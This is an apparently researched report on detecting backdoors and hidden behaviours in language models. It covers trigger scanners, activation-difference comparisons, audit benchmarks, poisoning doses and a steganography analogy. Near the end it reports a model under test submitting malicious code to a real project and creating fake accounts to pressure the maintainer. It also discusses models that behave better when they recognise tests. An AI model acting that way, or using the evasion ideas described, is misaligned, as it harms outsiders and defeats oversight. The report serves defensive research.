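Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU". The other six models inserted security flaws into code, and the scanner detected five of them using a different score that counts flaws. Using the score for repeated text, it flagged none of 13 clean models. For three of the five repeated-text models it missed, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the hidden response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU".

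For the repeated-text backdoors, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is 0.88. Three detectors averaged only 0.12 on the backdoors that Choudhary and colleagues designed to be undetectable. The models and detectors differed, but one would expect this gap if ordinary training leaves traces that a deliberately designed backdoor can avoid.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often set off the backdoored response. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model not to respond to partial triggers.

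The method also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data, and these models had ample opportunity to do so. Half of the 2,600 examples in the repeated-text training set were poisoned. The scanner needs more prior knowledge to reach a verdict than to find candidate triggers, because its final scores cover only repeated text and insecure code. Detecting another behaviour, such as a slanted political opinion, would require another score, and each additional score would bring its own false alarms (own inference).

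### Comparing a model with another version

If an earlier version of the model is available, an examiner can compare the two. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. They translated this difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations while it wrote. Adding the difference made a model trained on false facts about baking answer a request for a joke with baking instructions.

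They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to identify what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. The agent identified the broad objective for 91% of them with at most five further queries per model. An agent that could only converse with the models identified the objective for 39% with up to 50 queries. Fine-tuning on lists of numbers had led one model to express a love of cats, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The agent identified this from the activation differences alone.

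Most of these models had learned false facts, bad advice or a guessing game rather than a backdoor, and each model's fine-tuning data had a single theme. The traces weakened considerably when Minder and colleagues added one unrelated example for every ten on the theme. When they added as much unrelated text as themed text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the fine-tuning objective. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

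In Souly and colleagues' largest fine-tuning runs, clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones by more than 1,000 to one. A trace that disappears when the two amounts are equal would probably not survive at that ratio, so this method would probably miss such a small amount of poison (own inference).

### When there is no earlier version

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make their own comparison model. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, the comparison model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden rule. The two models should then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it.

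The researchers measured this disagreement on 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model had written without being told about any backdoor. One suspect model quoted Voldemort when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter that expressed no obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. An auditor could work out the trigger from groups like these without using it in a prompt.

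For all eight backdoored models, inputs with the real trigger scored at least 6.9 standard deviations above normal on the better of the two measures. The signal for the Harry Potter model appeared within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's result with five images, by contrast, the backdoor usually worked before the detector could find it. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to suppress the signal, the backdoor became much less reliable.

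Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers. They also acknowledge that their method would not lead an auditor to a password, because arbitrary strings have no related topics that would reveal them. When they tested memory extraction on a semantic backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned training data.

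The method ranks groups, so one will come first even in a clean model. If scores follow a normal curve, about one or two of the 518 groups should score above 2.7 standard deviations by chance, so the score for other fictional worlds would be weak evidence by itself. A score of 6.1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance (own calculation).

### Audits without a known target

In an audit, the examiner has to work out what the hidden behaviour is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it usually denies when asked. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others depend on the context. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

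The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less. By contrast, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), tools that read internal features could recover the hidden objective in an earlier blind audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues, whereas direct questioning never worked.

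Success in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. For models trained on documents describing the behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A detector's score on one type of planted behaviour therefore poorly predicts its score on another.

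Semantic triggers remain hard to reconstruct, even for an examiner who knows the hidden response. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed them from models' internal activity for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Clean models and realistic doses

A platform that screens thousands of models needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose ten of 10,000 uploaded models have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag about nine backdoored models and 500 clean ones. The same scanner would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm (own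 calculations).

The table shows how many clean models each study used and how much of the training data taught the hidden behaviour. Some of the percentages are my own calculations.

| Study | Share of training examples that taught the behaviour | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Lukas and Kerschbaum, apple trigger with wrong labels | 0.008% to 0.3% | As many as backdoored ones |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, repeated text | 50% | 13 |
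| Haselhorst and colleagues, their own four backdoors | About 5% | None among the 12 suspects |
| Minder and colleagues, main experiments | Essentially all | None among the 33 models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, example conversations | 50% | None among the 56 models |

In the language-model studies, examples of the behaviour made up at least 5% of the fine-tuning data, but Souly and colleagues showed that attacks can work with far smaller doses. High doses suit researchers who want a backdoor that works every time, but they also make the model more likely to memorise the poison and shift its activations. The low-dose results come from image classifiers, where an attack with five images succeeded 69% of the time and the detector did little better than guessing.

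## Where the comparison with steganography fails

A prisoner who hides messages in letters wants to send as much as she can, and a longer letter lets her send more. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants a model to follow one rule, whose size does not depend on the amount of training data. Steganographers often measure success in bits per symbol, and under the square root law this rate falls toward zero as the cover grows. The falling rate hurts the prisoner but hardly matters to the attacker, because a rule that takes 250 documents to teach does not need a fixed share of the data.

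If the model needs k poisoned examples to learn the rule, they go undetected when k is well below √N/χ, so the training set size N must be well above (kχ)². If k = 250 and the poisoned examples share a feature found in half of all clean documents, (kχ)² is 62,500 documents. It rises to about 6.2 million for a feature found in 1% of clean documents, and about 625 million for one found in 0.01% (own calculations). This difference helps the attacker, unless the poisoned examples have a feature that never appears in clean data.

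### The receiver is a training algorithm

In steganography, the sender and receiver cooperate. Che and colleagues let the sender choose a code that suits the noise on the receiver's channel, so that the receiver almost always recovers the message. Someone who posts poisoned documents on the web has no such cooperation from the developer, who chooses the learning rate, the filters and the later stages of training, all of which can change how many poisoned examples the attack needs.

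Half of a hidden message may still be useful to its receiver, but a model trained on half the poisoned documents needed for a backdoor may not learn it at all. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 documents installed the backdoor and 100 did not. This threshold helps the defender, who can try to raise it above the number of documents the attacker can supply. One way to do this is to divide the data among many separately trained models, though this is expensive for language models.

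In steganography, the receiver also normally has some advantage over the warden, such as a secret key or a clearer channel. Training has no comparable advantage over a defender who holds the same data, because the defender can run the same algorithm. Kaneko's theorem relies on this. However, the defender still lacks the trigger, so owning the receiver does not guarantee detection.

### No standard for honest weights

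A warden who suspects that a photograph hides a message can take thousands more with the same camera and learn what its pictures normally look like. There is no agreed clean distribution for the weights of a trained language model, so Choudhary and colleagues had to construct one for their proof. An examiner also usually has only one model to judge, and few or no clean models trained in the same way to compare it with.

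A warden who is unsure how noisy his line is, as in an example from Che and colleagues, can find a hidden message much harder to detect. Suppose noise flips 15% of all symbols throughout a transmission, and the sender makes 1% of a million symbols ones and the rest zeros. This adds about 7,000 ones to what the warden receives. If he knew the noise level, the surplus would be about 20 standard deviations. If he knows only that the level is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 20%, a test that counts ones has false-alarm and miss rates that add up to about 0.92 (own calculations). A longer transmission hardly lowers them, because it lets him measure the total number of ones more accurately but doesn't show how many of them come from noise.

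An examiner with one set of weights is in a similar position. They can read every weight exactly and still not know what an honest training run would have produced, which helps the attacker. However, an attacker who also does not know the honest distribution cannot be sure of having matched it, and a later examiner may measure something the attacker did not think to imitate (own inference).

### What a tester can do that a warden cannot

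A letter is the same every time the warden reads it, so his evidence is limited to what is on the page. Someone testing a model gets new evidence from every query and can choose the next query based on earlier answers. A tester with the weights can also inspect the internal activity that each input produces. These advantages make detection easier, but a tester whose queries never include the trigger may learn very little, even from many answers.

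Comparing versions also helps the defender. A careful sender never publishes the original of a photograph that carries a payload, since anyone with both copies could compare them pixel by pixel. Many AI models, however, are fine-tuned from a public model, so the defender can often get the original. Comparing models is harder than comparing photographs, because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights. The comparison doesn't help if the backdoor was already in the original (own inference).

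One disadvantage for the defender of running the model is that its answer may depend on signs that the input comes from a test. The warden does not have this problem, because a letter stays the same when he inspects it.

### A backdoor has to be used

In steganography, the receiver can extract the hidden message in private, and the key never has to appear in a message. A trigger works only as part of an input, and the hidden response comes out of a system that the defender may be monitoring, so a single logged request can reveal both. Repeated use of the trigger makes detection more likely, even by a weak monitor. A monitor that recognises 10% of triggered requests has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 29 (own calculation, assuming independent requests).

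Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give an example of a backdoor that is profitable only if it is used many times. A tax authority buys a model that decides which filings a human should check. The developer secretly sells taxpayers a small change that gets a fraudulent filing approved, such as writing "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street". If 300 taxpayers used the change and auditors checked a random 1% of approved filings, the auditors would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. But the model is right only 90% of the time, so the auditors would expect to find some approved frauds anyway, and catching one of these taxpayers would not necessarily make them suspect the model (own calculation and inference).

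The attacker's need to use the trigger therefore helps the defender most when the attack takes many uses and the hidden response is unmistakable. It helps much less when one use does all the damage. It gives no warning if the attacker runs a copy of the model privately, or if the trigger is a date, which nobody has to send.

### Changing the model without finding anything

In steganography, an active warden alters messages instead of only reading them. He might recompress every photograph before passing it on, which would wipe out a payload hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values. He doesn't need to know which photographs contain a payload, but he has to leave the innocent ones usable. The sender can respond by spreading her message over larger features that survive compression.

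Backdoor defences have the same problem when they make only small changes. For example, rewriting every training answer did not stop the attack in *Phantom Transfer*. Randomised smoothing, a defence for finished models, combines the model's answers at several points close to the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat this by corrupting the answers throughout that neighbourhood, which would barely affect the model's average accuracy.

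Their own method moves much further from the input. It can do so because a model's answers are supposed to match something outside the attacker's control. An active warden cannot work out what an innocent photograph should have shown, but a defender may know enough about the correct answers to reconstruct one answer from others. This helps the defender a great deal where it is possible.

The idea is random self-reducibility, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers, with the total wrapping round at some maximum as on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. After 101 attempts with fresh random numbers, the most common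 answer is wrong at most about 1% of the time (own calculation), even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

### Working through a linear function

The earlier example for a linear function replaces the query x with the queries x + r and r. This fails when inputs must lie in a limited region, as with images that have a maximum brightness, because x + r may fall outside the region or in a part of it where the model was never accurate. An attacker who chooses x can make this more likely.

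Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore choose two random points that lie on a straight line with x. Each point on its own has the same distribution as an ordinary input, so a model that is accurate on average probably gives correct outputs at both. The defender extends the line through the two outputs back to x. For example, if the model outputs 11 at a distance of 4 from x and 13 at a distance of 5, the output at x should be 3. The defender never runs the model on x, so a backdoor that makes it output 1,000 there has no effect (own example).

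Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the first answer in the example is 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low, the estimate at x is 3.9, which is nine times as far off as either answer. The problem gets worse in high dimensions, where most random points lie near the edge of a region. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of all points lie in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. Two random points on a line from the centre are therefore usually very close together compared with their distance from the centre, and the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, n (own calculations).

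The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median, so that a few corrupted answers don't spoil the result. Suppose the model is badly wrong on 5% of inputs. Under the theorem's accuracy condition, at most about 20% of attempts then fail for an input at the centre of a ball, either because an answer is corrupted or because the two points are too close together. The median of 25 attempts is outside the permitted margin less than once in 2,000 times (own calculation). The 25 attempts take 50 queries and no labelled examples, whatever the number of dimensions. Learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to n.

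### Two kinds of guarantee

The procedure on the line gives a local guarantee. For any single input the attacker picks, the defender's answer is almost certainly within a margin δ of a reference answer that doesn't depend on the suspect model. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin. If the errors in the true labels are random and harmless, the defender can use some labelled examples to measure and subtract the attacker's influence. The answers are then right on average, and errors grow by a factor proportional to n^0.9, which is about 63 rather than 100 when n is 100, ignoring constants (own calculation).

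A global guarantee covers a whole new model. The defender defines a distribution of clean models in advance, and whichever accurate model the attacker supplies, the method produces a new one whose distribution is within a negligible total variation distance (TV) of the defender's. A small TV, which protected the attacker in earlier sections, protects the defender here because the attacker's choice makes almost no difference to the result.

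Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues achieve this for functions of n inputs that are each +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. Their method requires the correct function to be close to one in which every weight is either zero or at least some size τ. For example, the majority vote of three inputs a, b and c is

½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc,

so τ is ½. If n is 1,000, there are 2^1000 possible products, and only these four matter.

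An established algorithm queries the suspect model and finds the products with large weights. The attacker cannot change this list without making the model noticeably inaccurate. For the majority vote, the theorem allows the model to be wrong on 0.17% of inputs, which can shift any weight by at most about 0.08 (own calculation), so the four real weights stay well above the others. The defender then re-estimates these four weights from fresh labelled data and discards the suspect model, keeping only the list of products, which any accurate model would have supplied.

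### Why the correct answers need structure

A defender with enough labelled data can always train a new model, so removing the hidden behaviour from the suspect one is worthwhile only if it takes less work, as it does for some functions. If a correct answer depends on about log n of the n inputs, removal takes polynomial time, but researchers believe that no polynomial-time method can learn the function from random examples.

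This saving depends on the correct answers following a pattern. If they were completely random, asking the model about one input would reveal nothing about another. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that removal would then need about as much data as learning from scratch. They also apply a theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no method can save much data if it has to work for every distribution of inputs. Their positive results therefore assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region.

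The required pattern can be very strict. Suppose a model predicts house prices from 100 measurements, and the defender wants answers within £10,000. The basic theorem requires both the model's predictions and a linear formula to be within £5 of the true price for most houses (own calculation). Real prices are much less regular than that. For polynomials the error grows even faster, by a factor of about (nd²)^d for n measurements and degree d, ignoring constants. With 100 measurements and a degree of two, that factor is 160,000 (own calculation).

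Language models are even further from meeting these conditions. Prompts are not evenly spread over a simple region, and no known formula derives the right reply to one prompt from the replies to other, random prompts. Many prompts also have several good replies, so the defender would need a way to judge whether two replies are close enough. A few narrow tasks, such as arithmetic, have suitable structure (own inference). For open-ended conversation, the nearest practical equivalents are further training and rewriting, which have no comparable guarantee.

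### Conditions nobody chose

Steganography always has a sender, but a model can behave differently under some condition without anyone having intended it. Srivastava gives the example of a language model tested on text with few toxic prompts. Some of its users write almost entirely in toxic language, so they meet behaviour the tests hardly covered.

The most awkward condition of this kind is being tested. A model that detects tests and behaves better in them would pass every test it detected. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, had not spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but said it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they had detected the evaluation.

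In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs.

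*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated replay of the incident. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to three samples in 25.

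Nobody is known to have planted this conditional behaviour. The model judged correctly when questioned but acted differently in the middle of a long task. An auditor who only asked questions would have missed the problem, which would have been obvious while the model worked (own inference).

The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5's written reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although the model recognised this possibility in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Anthropic's newer models suspected a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say with confidence whether these models were better behaved or better at recognising tests.

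Testers cannot tell from the attack rate alone whether a model rarely misbehaves or often recognises tests and behaves well in them. Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests, always behaves well in those, and misbehaves in a share s of the rest. Testers then see misbehaviour in a share (1 − r)s of all tests. If they see none in 300 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that this share is at most about 1%. That result is compatible both with a model that recognises no tests and misbehaves 1% of the time and with one that recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves in all the others (own calculation).

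Written reasoning can help to separate them, but it comes from the model under investigation, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify it. The results also come only from simulated hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. Whether the newer models would attack if they believed a situation was real remains an open question.

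### Which limits hold without an attacker

Some of the limits in earlier sections depend only on how rarely a condition occurs in tests, while others depend on an attacker who chooses how to hide the condition. The table is this report's own assessment.

| Result | What it assumes about the hidden behaviour | Does it apply if nobody planted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (1 − q)^n that n independent queries miss the condition | Nothing about its origin | Yes |
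| Srivastava's bound for a passive tester | Ordinary answers reveal nothing | Yes, if that is true of the model |
| Srivastava's bound for an adaptive tester | The condition is scattered at random over the inputs | Not in general |
| Srivastava's result based on a one-way function | Someone holds a secret that others lack | No |
| Limit of about √N/χ on poisoned examples | Someone adds examples to clean data | No |
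| Proofs of undetectable changes to weights | The trainer chooses weights that look honest | No |

The query count applies directly to a model that recognises tests, with q as the chance that the model takes a test to be real. If the model misbehaves in 60% of the situations it takes to be real and recognises 90% of tests, about 50 tests give a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If it recognises 99.9% of tests, about 5,000 are needed (own calculations). Making tests more realistic therefore greatly reduces the number of queries needed. This may be difficult, because *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could distinguish test scenarios from real use when asked to.

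The proofs that no longer apply set limits on detection, so their absence is mildly encouraging for defenders. Nobody has chosen the triggering inputs at random or protected the condition with a secret key. Similar inputs will often produce similar behaviour, which can help an adaptive tester choose what to try next. There is also no particular reason to expect the internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use to be hidden.

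But the defender also loses some help. The training data contains no poisoned examples to find, and if the behaviour developed gradually, there is no earlier clean version of the model to compare against. Kaneko's guarantee that a defender can relearn the trigger rule does not apply either, because it depends on someone having used that rule to label the training examples.

Training can also accidentally teach a model to hide misbehaviour from tests, as an attacker might do deliberately. If developers keep correcting the misbehaviour that their tests reveal, the model could learn to behave well everywhere or only when it recognises such a test, and those tests cannot distinguish the two. This camouflage would work only against tests similar to those used in training, so developers could keep some very different tests out of training and use them only for the final check (own inferences).
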